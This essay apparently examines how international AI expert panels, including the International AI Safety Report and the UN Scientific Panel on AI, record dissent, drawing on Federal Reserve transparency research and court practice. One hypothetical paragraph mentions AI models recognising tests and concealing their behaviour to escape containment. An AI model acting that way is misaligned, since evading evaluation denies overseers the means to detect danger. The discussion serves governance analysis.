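In an invented example, three forecasters expect AI to add 0, 1 and 2 percentage points to growth if AI progress is slow, and 1, 2 and 3 points if it is rapid. The variance within each scenario is about 0.67. The two averages are 1 and 2, so the variance between scenarios is 0.25. About 73% of the total (0.67 of 0.92) is therefore disagreement that would remain even if everyone knew how fast AI would improve. In the real exercise, the vast majority of the disagreement was of this kind. The UN Panel concludes that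 the debate is about how labour markets will absorb AI, not whether AI will advance. That conclusion is probably more useful to a labour ministry than the median forecast.

Anyone can also check an elicited forecast later, which is a practical advantage over a carefully negotiated sentence. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited by Bengio and colleagues, experts gave even odds that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. According to the UN Panel, the best score by July 2026 was already 88% on a set that includes research-level problems. The experts were far too cautious, and a panel that knew this could give less weight to similar forecasts. Nobody could have learned as much from a prediction that mathematical skills "may continue to improve".

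Writing elicitation questions that everyone interprets the same way is slow, though, so a panel could only do it for a few important findings. A narrow spread of answers, like a lopsided vote, also proves little if the experts have all read the same sources.

### One split written four ways

In a hypothetical example, a panel of 40 considers whether the safeguards that companies use today would contain a highly autonomous AI system, meaning one that can pursue a goal for weeks without supervision. Twenty-six members think the safeguards would probably fail, and 14 think they would probably hold. The panel needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a finding, so the 26 are one vote short.

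The members might agree on a compromise sentence: "Current safeguards may not contain highly autonomous AI systems in all circumstances." All 40 can sign it because no safeguard works in all circumstances. But readers can't tell from it that most of the panel expects the safeguards to fail, or that the members disagreed.

The panel could instead give a range, such as "Members put the probability of failure between 5% and 95%." This is honest about the disagreement but makes the panel look uninformed. The range depends entirely on the two most extreme members, and it would be the same if the other 38 all said 60%. A range can also leave out possibilities that a panel could not quantify, just as the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections left out some ice-sheet losses.

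A passage with two interpretations might read: "Twenty-six members judge that the safeguards would probably fail, mainly because models can recognise tests and conceal what they do, so developers may not notice that a system is dangerous. Fourteen judge that the safeguards would probably hold, mainly because such behaviour has so far been crude and operators can limit what a system can access." Readers learn the size of each group and its main reasons, but not how sure the members are. The 26 might all put the chance of failure at 90% and the 14 at 10%, or the figures might be 55% and 45%, in which case the members nearly agree that they don't know.

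The panel could show this by publishing the distribution of estimates:

| Estimated probability that the safeguards fail | Members |
|---|---|
| 5–20% | 5 |
| 21–40% | 6 |
| 41–49% | 3 |
| 51–60% | 12 |
| 61–80% | 9 |
| 81–95% | 5 |

Fifteen of the 40 are close to even odds, so the two groups are closer than the vote suggested. But the table leaves out the reasons, and its numbers look more exact than they are. One member may have counted a brief escape as failure while another counted only a permanent loss of control. No event will settle who was right, because the question is about a hypothetical system and has no deadline.

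The last two versions make up for most of each other's weaknesses. Together they would take up about half a page and give a minister the numbers, the reasons and the strength of opinion. The panel should add its definitions of "contain" and "highly autonomous", since some of the disagreement may disappear once members use the same ones. An average would be a bad substitute for the table. If the 26 said 90% and the 14 said 10%, the average would be 62%, which is not close to what any member believes.

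### How the two AI reports describe disputes

Neither of the two global AI reports gives readers this much. Two passages from each show what is missing:

| Passage | Is it clear what experts dispute? | How many hold each view? | Why do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026, loss of control | Yes | No count | Partly explained |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, jobs | Mostly | No count | Explained |
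| UN Panel's July report, economic forecasts | Partly | A median but no count | Explained, mostly in a footnote |
| UN Panel's July report, elections | No | No count | Not explained |

Bengio and colleagues state plainly that experts disagree about how likely and how severe loss of control could be. Some experts consider even human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Readers can judge how common each view is only by counting the references, six for the worried side and four for the other, and they can infer little from those counts about how many researchers hold each view. The executive summary's paragraph on loss of control also omits the disagreement, and many ministers will read only the summary.

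The passage on jobs is better. Some economists expect modest effects on employment, and others argue that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. They also mention the disagreement in the executive summary. But the pessimists' claim is conditional, so an economist could accept it and still expect modest effects. Bengio and colleagues could have made this clearer by reporting how many economists expect AI to surpass people at nearly all tasks.

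Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* reports that experts already disagreed about jobs and loss of control when the interim version came out in May 2024. A count of expert views in every edition would show whether opinion has changed since then.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more specific about economic forecasts. It gives low, middle and extreme estimates, followed by the median from the elicitation, and explains in a footnote where most of the disagreement lies. But the figures don't measure the same thing. The low estimate is a gain of under 1% in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. The middle estimate is that total output would be 5 to 7% higher. The median from the elicitation is a rate of 1.2% a year by 2030. The panel calls this AI's contribution to productivity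 in the main text, but in the footnote it calls it productivity growth, which would normally include gains unrelated to AI. If it is AI's contribution, it adds up to about 6% over five years, and the typical forecaster is far more optimistic than the low estimate, but if it is all productivity growth, readers can't compare the two.

The UN Panel doesn't mention any disagreement about loss of control. It states that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more agency and that current oversight can't manage this adequately. Perhaps all 40 members accept that the risk is growing and differ only about how large it is. But a government that relied on the July report alone would not learn that experts are divided over whether catastrophe is plausible at all, even though Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also oversaw the other report, which describes that division.

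The panel's box on elections mentions a dispute, but readers can't tell what it is about. The panel describes several incidents, including robocalls with a cloned voice of a head of state and the Romanian presidential election that a court annulled. It then says that "some experts" associate recent examples with AI-enabled interference while "others contest that characterization". The objection presumably concerns Romania, where a platform disputes a finding that it showed test accounts far more content supporting one candidate, and where the annulment is still under legal dispute. It's hard to see how anyone could make the same objection to a cloned voice that urged people not to vote. With one more sentence, the panel could have tied the objection to the Romanian case and named the contested facts.

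## Published minority opinions

Even a fair description of both sides in the main text may not satisfy Osei and Lind, because the majority writes that text. They may want the panel to publish a minority opinion, in which they choose the arguments and the wording. This also lets them stay on the panel after losing a vote.

A panel should decide how such opinions work before anyone wants to file one. If it waits until Osei and Lind have objected, members will judge every proposed rule by whether it helps or hurts those two. The rules that exist or that researchers have proposed for AI panels leave many questions open:

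| Question | International AI Safety Report | Oxford proposal for a UN panel | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file? | Nominees of governments and international organisations | Any state on the council; the industry and civil society councils if unanimous | No published rule |
| When? | After seeing a near-final version | When the council reviews the experts' text | No published rule |
| How long may it be? | No limit stated | No limit stated | No published rule |
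| Does it need evidence? | No requirement stated | No requirement stated | No published rule |
| Does the majority reply? | No provision | No provision | No published rule |
| Where does it appear? | Footnote or appendix | Footnote | No published rule |

### The procedure of the International AI Safety Report

Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, nominees who still disagree with the near-final version after the chair has ruled must be allowed to have their views noted. The chair therefore can't refuse to note an objection because it is weak or embarrassing. But "noted" is vague, and the procedures do not specify whether the nominee or the secretariat writes the note.

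The British government wrote these procedures for the first report only, but the right to a dissenting note seems to have continued. The government's web page for Bengio's January 2025 edition describes the procedures as agreed between the chair and the nominees. In July 2025, during work on the 2026 edition, the government updated its notice about the nominees but kept the statement that the report could include dissenting views. The only change it logged was a new membership list.

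### Ireland's objections in 2024

One of the 32 nominees used the option in May 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) included a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, whom the Irish government had nominated. They total fewer than 150 words. They are in the third person ("Noted concern that…"), cite no sources and have no reply beside them.

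In the first entry, Seoighe objected to the report's negative tone. He acknowledged its statement that the future of AI was not predetermined, but thought its language could still make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. He thought this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

Seoighe's entry does not identify any sentence he wanted to change, so it is hard to know what the chair could have done with this objection. The conclusion mentions better education, medicine and research before it turns to unemployment, terrorism and loss of control, so the tone is not uniformly dark. The report also set out to identify risks and ways of reducing them, and explicitly did not try to cover all of AI's benefits. Much of what Seoighe disliked probably followed from that choice of scope, which was the chair's to make, and an objection to the scope itself would have been easier to answer.

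In the second, more specific entry, Seoighe asked for future versions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the flow of information, from a social as well as a technical perspective, and to cover regulation alongside technical solutions. He also called it a significant omission that the interim report lacked material on human rights assessments, which examine a system's effects on people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it. A reader can check most of these points against the report's contents list. For example, the report has a section on disinformation, but its chapter on reducing risks is about technical approaches.

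### What happened to Seoighe's requests

Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee when the UK government published the first full edition in January 2025. Its introduction includes a statement, absent from the interim report's introduction, that AI helps people and organisations most of the time and in most applications. This may have been a response to his complaint about tone, but the introduction does not connect the two. The chapter on managing risks still covered technical approaches.

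The 2026 edition went further towards his second request by adding institutional practices and a section on how societies can become more resilient. It moved in the opposite direction on human rights, leaving the subject to other assessments such as that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's July 2026 report has a section on human rights, information and democracy.

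Two different reports eventually covered a good part of what Seoighe wanted, but this took more than two years, and a reader has to compare four documents to discover it. A two-sentence reply from Bengio in May 2024 would have been much more helpful. He could have accepted the point about non-technical measures and explained that human rights assessments were outside the report's scope. In a two-page note printed just before Seoighe's entries, he called balance "especially important" to him and listed improvements for the next version, but he did not mention either entry.

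Neither of the two full editions lists a "Differing views" section in its contents, though individual objections could still appear in footnotes, which the procedures allow. The lack of a section is poor evidence that everyone agreed, since the interim report and the January 2025 edition both state that their contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Published dissents can therefore be far fewer than actual disagreements. Some nominees may have thought the main text described the debate well enough. Others may have lacked time or not wanted to put their government's name to an objection.

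### Who may file and when

Of the 96 experts who contributed to the January 2025 edition, 33 were nominees with a right to a note. Most of the others were writers and senior advisers, who had no such right even though they knew the evidence best. Writers "assume shared credit" under the UK government's procedures, and the report publishes their names, so a writer who loses an argument about a chapter is publicly associated with the result. The only protection is a general disclaimer that the report does not represent any individual's views, which applies to all writers and so does not show who disagreed.

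The Oxford proposal has a similar gap. Morse and colleagues reserve footnotes for the council's 40 states and the two advisory councils. The expert committee of 15 to 20 members could approve a working group's report by a two-thirds vote, so as many as six experts could be outvoted. They would have no right to a footnote, and neither would the UN's other 153 member states until they got a seat on the council. Because the industry council must be unanimous, one large developer could block a dissent that every small company supported.

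Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to treaty reservations. The comparison makes political sense because 14 of the 40 states could stop the council from approving a report, and a government that can record its objection has less reason to try to block approval. But a reservation changes what a country must do, while a footnote has no effect on whether a finding is true. A state that objects to a forecast about AI agents should therefore have to give a scientific reason, which the Oxford plan does not require.

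For a body like the UN Panel, whose members are jointly responsible for the text, the simplest rule would let any member file a minority opinion alone. Requiring three or four signatures would keep out eccentric opinions, but it would also silence a lone specialist. On a panel with seven domains, only one member may understand a particular finding well enough to see what is wrong with it.

The International AI Safety Report's nominees get their chance late, when the text is nearly final. By then the writers have little time to answer an objection or act on it. But members can't write a precise objection to a text that is still changing. A panel could handle this with a short fixed timetable:

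1. The members vote, and the chair freezes the text.
2. Within a week, anyone who rejects a finding submits an opinion.
3. Within another week, the majority replies or proposes new wording, which needs the same level of support as the original finding.
4. The minority has a few days to revise or withdraw its opinion, and the panel publishes everything together at the end of the third week.

Even the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which is rising quickly, would grow by only about 7 to 13% in three weeks, and some reports already have that much time between completion and publication. The January 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024 and came out 55 days later. In between, OpenAI announced striking results for a new model called o3, and Bengio, the panel's chair, added a note about them. A panel could also use this time to add a note from two members who disagree with the report.

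### Evidence, length and the majority's reply

A panel that prints every objection it receives will eventually print some bad ones. Requiring evidence for all of them would exclude reasonable complaints about scope, tone or values, for which nobody can cite an experiment, so the requirement should depend on the type of objection. Members who dispute a fact should cite sources that meet the same standard as those in the main text. Members who dispute wording or emphasis should identify the passage and propose a replacement. Seoighe could have met that second requirement in a few extra lines, which would have given the chair a specific change to accept or refuse.

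The members whose finding is disputed shouldn't apply the rule themselves, because eight people who are sure they are right will tend to find the other two's evidence inadequate. Outsiders, such as the monitors the InterAcademy Council used for its own review, could check that the dissenters' sources exist and support their claims. Readers should decide whether those sources outweigh the majority's evidence.

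Opinions also need a length limit. The UN Panel's July report is just under 60 pages long, and if each of its 40 members wrote one page of dissent, it would grow by two thirds. A limit per disputed finding works better than a limit per person because it encourages members with the same objection to write together. Three hundred words would be twice what Seoighe used for both his entries, leaving room to cite evidence. With equal space for a reply, five disputed findings would add at most 3,000 words. Dissenters who need more space could publish a longer paper elsewhere and cite it.

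Before either side writes its own text, the two sides should write a short joint statement of what they both accept, what exactly they dispute, and what evidence might change their minds. This takes some effort, but without the statement, the opinion and the reply often address different questions.

For the sentence about AI agents and month-long research projects, the joint statement might read:

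> All ten members accept that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that trend continued from half an hour in early 2026, it would reach a month of work (160 hours) between late 2028 and late 2030. We disagree about whether the trend will last and whether it applies to research. Tests on week-long research projects would help settle both questions.

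Osei and Lind might then write:

> We would replace "will" with "may". The trend comes from software tasks, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Research rarely has such a check, and a mistake in the first week can ruin the work of the next three. None of the studies the panel reviewed covers projects of this length.

And the other eight might reply:

> We keep "will" because agents have also improved quickly at mathematics and data analysis, which are outside the field where the trend began. We accept that no study covers month-long projects and have added this to the finding.

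A minister can read all three passages in a minute or two and see that the dispute is mostly about whether progress in software carries over to research. A vote count of eight to two would not show this. The dissenters lost the vote but still improved the finding, because the majority had to admit a gap in its evidence.

Replying to the minority opinion gives the majority the advantage of the last word. Letting the dissenters read the reply and revise their opinion once partly offsets this advantage. Further rounds would add little, and the panel has to publish eventually.

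### Where the opinion appears

In the interim report, the executive summary begins on page 9 and Seoighe's entries are on page 86, between the chair's note and the glossary. The summary notes that researchers disagree about the likelihood of severe risks and the speed of progress. But Seoighe was worried about the impression the report would make on policymakers, many of whom would have stopped reading about 70 pages before his entries.

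Bengio's note on o3 in the January 2025 edition is much better placed. It begins on page 11, before the key findings and the executive summary. Results that might change how readers should understand the whole report belong there, and so does an objection to one of its main findings.

Partial translation makes the problem worse. The British government's website offered the full January 2025 edition of Bengio's report in English, but only the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Officials working in those languages would have missed any dissent that was only in a footnote or an appendix.

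Press releases reach more people than either version. The United Nations (2026) announced in its 1 July release that the UN Panel "warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities. If 14 of the 40 members had rejected that warning and the panel had printed their reasons at the back, the press office could have issued the same sentence, and journalists would have had no reason to look for the other view.

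The panel can prevent this by attaching the dissent to the finding wherever the finding appears. A full opinion would be too long for a summary or a press release, but a clause such as "14 of the 40 members disagree, for reasons given on page 50" would fit in both. The full text could follow the finding in its chapter. An appendix is better for objections to the report as a whole, like Seoighe's complaint about tone.

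The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not given dissenters anywhere to record their disagreement. Its July report lists no section for minority views in its contents and names all 40 members at the front. A member who rejected a major finding is therefore listed in the same way as the person who drafted it. Before its next annual report, the panel could try publishing minority opinions in a thematic brief, where the procedure would be easier to manage because the text is short and covers one subject.

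### Leaving instead of dissenting

A panel member with no way to publish an objection can keep quiet, talk to the press or leave. Leaving attracts the most attention, though it is often the option that reveals the least about what the member objected to.

The United States had a nominee, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, for both the interim report and the edition that the UK government published in January 2025. Khan did not record a differing view in May 2024. The United States is the only one of the 30 countries that Bengio and colleagues no longer list in 2026, and Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to back the new edition. Other governments cannot tell from the American absence alone whether Washington disputed a finding, disliked the process or had lost interest in international reports on AI safety, and each of these would call for a different response.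 Seoighe's 150 words, despite their faults, are much more informative.

Resigning also has disadvantages for the dissenting member. A UN Panel member who accepts 49 of 50 findings and resigns over the last one withdraws support from all 50 and loses any influence over later reports in the three-year term. Removing one's name from a single report while staying on the panel is less drastic, but readers still can't tell which finding prompted it. A minority opinion on the disputed finding would leave the member's support for the other 49 intact.

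Resignation makes more sense when a member objects to how the panel works. If the chair had withheld data from members, or the majority had refused to print a dissent that met the rules, publishing an opinion inside the report would make a process the member thinks is broken look more respectable. A panel could make such departures more informative by promising to publish a short statement from anyone who leaves and to answer it. The promise would require no work unless someone left, and it would give the chair another reason to treat members fairly.

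### Pressure, false balance and other objections

Some people worry that the right to publish a minority opinion gives each member a veto. A member might threaten to publish a dissent that would attract press coverage unless the others change "will" to "may". If the majority gives in to avoid bad headlines, the report will have the same bland wording that a unanimity requirement would have produced, and the disagreement that the rule was meant to expose will stay hidden.

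The threat is real but weaker than a veto, because the eight can publish their finding anyway. Lind could make the same threat without any rule, since she can always write a newspaper article. An official opinion is a stronger threat because it carries more authority, but it also has to meet requirements that a newspaper may not impose. If Lind has to cite evidence and the others can answer her on the same page, a weak objection will embarrass her more than them. If her objection is strong, the others should be worried and would be right to reconsider their finding.

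A dissenting member's leverage depends partly on timing. The UN Panel had to finish its July report before governments met in Geneva, so a member who announced a dissent two days before publication would have had far more leverage than one who did so a month earlier. A firm deadline for filing dissents removes most of that advantage. The panel could still publish a late opinion on its website or with its next brief.

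False balance is harder to avoid. If one member out of 40 gets 300 words and the other 39 get 300 words, the panel looks evenly split. It is still better to keep the space equal and put the numbers in the headings, as in "Opinion of one member" and "Reply of 39 members", because dividing the 600 words by votes would leave the dissenter only about 15. Some readers will still remember only that scientists disagreed, and the harm this does depends on how seeing disagreement affects their trust.

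Printing minority opinions also gives organised interests another way to contest findings they dislike. Four members of the UN Panel work mainly for large technology companies, and a company would benefit if its employee cast doubt on a warning about its product. But the employee might be right, and might know something about the product that nobody else on the panel does, so it would be a mistake to bar such members from dissenting. The panel should print relevant interests beside both the opinion and the majority's reply, because people who have built careers or raised funds on warnings about AI have interests too. This is easy if the opinions are signed, but even a brief description of an anonymous dissenter's employer may identify the dissenter.

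## Naming dissenters or keeping them anonymous

Osei and Lind have written their minority opinion, and the panel must decide whether to print their names under it. Names help readers judge the opinion, but they also let governments, employers and colleagues see whom to blame. Economists have studied how publicity changes what expert committee members are willing to say. Most of this research is on the US central bank, but much of what they found is relevant to scientific panels.

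### What readers gain from a name

Suppose Osei builds AI agents and Lind is a labour economist. A reader who knows this may give more weight to Osei's doubts about what agents will be able to do by 2030, and to Lind's doubts about wages. A reader who is told only that "two members disagreed" cannot weigh their doubts this way.

Readers can also check a named dissenter for conflicts of interest if the panel publishes its members' declarations. Without the declarations that Tucker and colleagues want from the UN Panel, readers can use a name to find a member's employer but not any shareholdings or consulting fees.

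Naming dissenters becomes more useful over several reports. If a member rejects four forecasts and is right about three, her fifth objection deserves attention. Readers would also notice a member who objects only to findings that could cost one industry money. Members who expect this scrutiny have a reason to file only objections they are prepared to defend.

### What a signature can cost

A member whose government punishes criticism may not dare to sign a dissent saying that the panel has understated the harm from state surveillance. An executive at an AI company who finds a warning too weak would have to contradict their employer in public to say so. Academics have less to fear from an employer, but in a small field the colleagues they contradict may later review their papers or grant applications.

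Pressure can also push members to dissent, as when a company wants its employee to object to a finding. Unsigned opinions make this pressure less effective because the company can't be sure that its employee wrote one. The secret ballot makes bribery harder in elections for a similar reason, since the buyer can't check how anyone voted.

Publicity can also encourage posturing. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, review economic theories in which experts care about their reputations. Experts who are unsure of their ability tend to go along with the group, while confident experts may exaggerate their disagreement with it to look clever. Signed opinions could therefore discourage a junior member from raising a good objection and encourage a famous member to raise a weak one.

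### Why experts present a united front

*On committees of experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) shows that concern for reputation leads committees to hide their disagreements. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives a simpler version of the argument.

In the simple version, a committee decides whether to go ahead with a project that is equally likely to turn out well or badly. A competent member knows which it will be, while an incompetent member's view is no better than chance. Members don't know whether they are competent. They want to make the right decision but also to look competent, and the public can't yet tell whether the project was a good idea.

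Suppose a panel has two members, each with a 50% chance of being competent. Two competent members always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time, so a public disagreement shows that at least one member is incompetent. By Bayes' rule, the public's estimate that a given member is competent rises from 50% to 60% if the two agree and falls to 33% if they disagree. Disagreeing in public hurts both members' reputations, even if one of them was right, so both prefer to hide it.

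In a larger group the dissenters bear almost all of the cost. The same assumptions give these estimates for the panel of ten when it splits eight to two:

| What the public sees | Chance that one of the eight is competent | Chance that Osei or Lind is competent |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's vote, by name | 67% | 0.1% |
| "Eight to two", without names | 53% | 53% |
| Apparent unanimity | 67% | 67% |

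Osei and Lind look very bad if the panel names them. Anonymity protects their reputations, but it shifts part of the damage to the other eight members, because the public can no longer tell who dissented. The eight then have a motive to reveal the dissenters or to press them to give in.

Swank and colleagues argue that members would still agree in public even if the truth later became known. After discussing the question in private, they all know which view is most likely to be right, and each wants the public to think they held it from the start.

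Members' concern for their reputations can also change what the panel decides. Suppose everyone knows that a ten-member panel can issue a bold warning only if all ten vote for it. A published warning then shows the public that all ten agreed, while silence might mean they were split. Members who care enough about looking competent may therefore vote for a warning they privately doubt.

The united-front argument assumes that able experts agree, which is doubtful for forecasts about AI. Suppose competent members are right 60% of the time and incompetent ones 50%. After an eight-to-two vote with names published, the public should put the chance that Osei, one of the two dissenters, is competent at 47%, and the chance for any one of the eight at 52%. Dissent on a question this hard is almost no evidence of incompetence. A panel can make signing a dissent less damaging to a member's reputation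 by telling readers which questions are so uncertain that good experts will often be wrong.

### How debate changed at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks, and 12 of these 19 vote at any meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members believed the staff then erased the tapes and kept no other record. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later decided to do the same for future meetings.

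Greenspan warned that releasing transcripts would make the Fed's meetings "nearly unproductive", according to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017). Economists could test whether he was right because the transcripts go back to years when members thought they were speaking privately.

Meade and Stasavage (2008) did so first, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They recorded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997, and how voting members then voted. They found that members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even after accounting for economic conditions and inflation forecasts.

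Swank and colleagues counted dissents by voting members in the same data, leaving out 1993. The figures for regional presidents below are the totals minus the governors:

| | 1989–1992 (32 meetings) | 1994–1997 (32 meetings) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken dissents, governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Spoken dissents, regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes, governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
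| Dissenting votes, regional presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13, a steeper drop than in spoken dissents, which fell from 48 to 27. But the Federal Reserve had always published votes by name, so the new policy gave members no direct reason to vote differently. Something else must have reduced dissent as well, such as a change in the economy. After allowing for such changes, Meade and Stasavage found that publication had no effect on votes but still reduced spoken dissent. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well they measured economic conditions.

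Swank and colleagues suspect that some of the argument moved into private meetings. Their model implies that a committee forced to debate in public will first settle its differences in private and then display agreement in public. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited governors before FOMC meetings to secure their votes. Greenspan later did this at a governors' meeting the day before, where Meyer found the exchange of ideas much livelier. The regional presidents did not take part in these discussions, which fits with their dissents falling less than the governors'. But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account doesn't establish that the private talks were new.

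### Better preparation and more conformity

Publicity might also make members work harder. Hansen and colleagues tested for both effects by comparing newcomers with veterans before and after November 1993. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from what they say on the record. Comparing people at the same meetings also controls for anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession.

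The main analysis covered the 19 members serving when the policy changed, from four years before the change to four years after. Hansen and colleagues used software to sort the members' words into topics. They treated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, separately from the less scripted debate about interest rates that follows.

In the first discussion, newcomers began to cite more numbers and raise a wider range of topics, which suggests better preparation. Their use of numbers rose by 48% of the earlier average, compared with colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. In the interest-rate debate, they made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions by the same measure, and kept closer to the topics that others raised. Their estimated probability of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by 3.5%.

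That last effect is small, and Hansen and colleagues found it using a measure they built from the topics members discussed. When they instead used Meade and Stasavage's record of who dissented, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. So the evidence that newcomers took less part in the debate is stronger than the evidence that they stopped dissenting.

Hansen and colleagues also measured members' influence by how much others later took up their topics. After 1993, newcomers had more influence on other members, including Greenspan, which suggests that the newcomers had more useful things to say. Hansen and colleagues therefore judge the benefit of better preparation to be at least as important as the loss from conformity. But a topic can also spread because it is fashionable, so influence is an imperfect sign of good information.

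The most recent study is more favourable to publicity. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, examined 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Publicity reduced the disagreement rate by about ten percentage points among governors and four among regional presidents. They also estimated that publicity made members less likely to recommend the right policy in booms, but more likely to do so in recessions and overall. They suggest that members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their usual preference for high or low rates. These estimates come from a model in which every situation is either a boom or a recession, with one correct policy for each.

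Iaryczower and colleagues also found that regional presidents paid more attention to local unemployment when they knew the public would eventually read their words. In the model, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes under publicity but not under secrecy. A signed opinion might similarly tempt some members of the UN Panel to write for an audience at home.

All of these studies concern the publication of whole conversations, including half-formed ideas, whereas a minority opinion is a finished text that its author has had time to check. The Federal Reserve evidence is therefore a better argument against publishing transcripts of a panel's meetings than against signed opinions. The UN Panel could publish the meeting summaries that Tucker and colleagues want without releasing transcripts, by following the Federal Reserve's older practice of issuing short accounts of each discussion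 that did not name the speakers.

However, named votes hid much of the disagreement. Between 1970 and 2008, according to Iaryczower and colleagues, 22% of members' voiced recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. Meyer, who never cast a dissenting vote, said members were expected to rally around the majority. If scientists behave similarly, a panel that publishes only signed opinions will miss most of its disagreements.

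### The judicial trilemma

International courts face a related problem. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that a court can secure at most two of three things: independent judges, judges accountable through reappointment, and votes that outsiders can trace to individual judges.

A judge whose term ends in a year has a reason to rule in favour of a powerful government if it can see her vote and help to block her reappointment. This puts her independence at risk. The court could protect her by barring second terms, but then governments could not refuse to reappoint a lazy or incompetent judge. It could instead keep second terms and issue unsigned judgments, but then outsiders would not know how she voted.

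The two groups on the FOMC offer a rough comparison. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years, though most finish a predecessor's term. Regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms and need the governors' approval to be appointed. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, said that a young president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. Yet after 1993, dissent fell more among the governors. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor also cares more about reputation than the typical president does. Fear of losing a post is evidently only one reason to keep quiet, so a ban on second terms would not remove all the pressure on dissenters.

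The UN General Assembly resolution that created the UN Panel neither allows nor forbids a second three-year term. If members can return in 2029, governments will influence who does, because the Assembly makes the appointments and the Secretary-General must consider governments' nominations. A member who wants a second term would then risk losing it by signing an opinion that offends a large group of states. The risk would be greatest in the last report before the appointments.

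Before anyone files a signed dissent, the Assembly could remove this source of pressure by ruling out consecutive terms. It would also need to stagger the terms so that the panel doesn't lose all its experienced members at once. Alternatively, it could base reappointment on attendance, drafting work and honest disclosure of interests. The resolution already requires candidates to commit to substantial participation. But it would be hard to prove that a government had voted against a member because of her attendance rather than her opinions.

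The nominees who advise Bengio on the International AI Safety Report are in a different position, because many are serving officials and a government can replace its nominee between editions without waiting for a term to end. In the UK government's list of July 2025, Britain's nominee is the chief scientific adviser of a government department. The American nominee is Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, who replaced Saif Khan.

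These officials answer to their governments as part of the job, so readers should not expect them to be independent. Publishing their objections by name does little harm because their governments probably approved the wording. The country matters more to readers than the person, so "Ireland's nominee" would be more informative than "Ciarán Seoighe" alone. The same list includes professors and the chief technology officer of Sony, who is Japan's nominee. It is less clear whether they speak for a government, so the panel should ask them to say in any dissent whether they do.

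One person can also hold both kinds of role. Balaraman Ravindran appears on the list as India's nominee and also sits on the UN Panel in a personal capacity. If he signed an objection, it might be India's position in one report and his own in the other, so the signature should state the capacity in which he is writing.

### How other bodies attribute disagreement

Existing bodies have made different choices. The European Medicines Agency names members who take a divergent position on a medicine, so readers can look them up in its database of interests. The European Food Safety Authority also publishes minority opinions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer can indicate how much support each interpretation has without naming the supporters. The UN Panel's July report gives neither names nor numbers.

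Central banks have also differed in how long they wait to release minutes. Hansen and colleagues note that the European Central Bank planned to release minutes of meetings before 2015 only after 30 years. The bank still explained each decision at a press conference.

Named dissent is easiest to defend for medicines, where a committee's decision has large consequences for particular companies and patients. The public has a strong interest in knowing whether a dissenter has ties to one of those companies. A forecast about AI agents affects companies less directly, but some panel findings concern a particular firm, as the UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident did. A panel could require dissenters to sign their dissents from findings like that and allow them more privacy on other findings.

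### Between a signature and full anonymity

A panel can combine some of the advantages of both approaches, but every compromise fails in certain circumstances.

**Publishing vote counts without names** tells readers how large the minority is and gives outsiders no direct way to punish its members. Anonymity fails, however, when the vote is lopsided and members talk. If a panel of 40 splits 38 to two, and 38 people tell reporters that they supported the finding, reporters can identify the two dissenters. The united-front model suggests that the 38 will be tempted to do so, because an unexplained split makes all 40 look worse. A panel would need a rule that members, including those in the majority, do not disclose their own votes.

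Breaking the count down by background makes dissenters easier to identify. Reporting that three of the UN Panel's four technology-company employees opposed a finding would put all four under suspicion, and if all four opposed it, the count would identify each of them.

**Unsigned opinions** give readers the dissenters' reasons as well as their number, but readers may be able to tell from the reasons who wrote them. The UN Panel has 40 members and seven domains, an average of fewer than six people per domain. An unsigned opinion about child safety in West Africa might have only one plausible author. In the hypothetical panel of ten, readers could easily guess who had written an objection full of labour economics.

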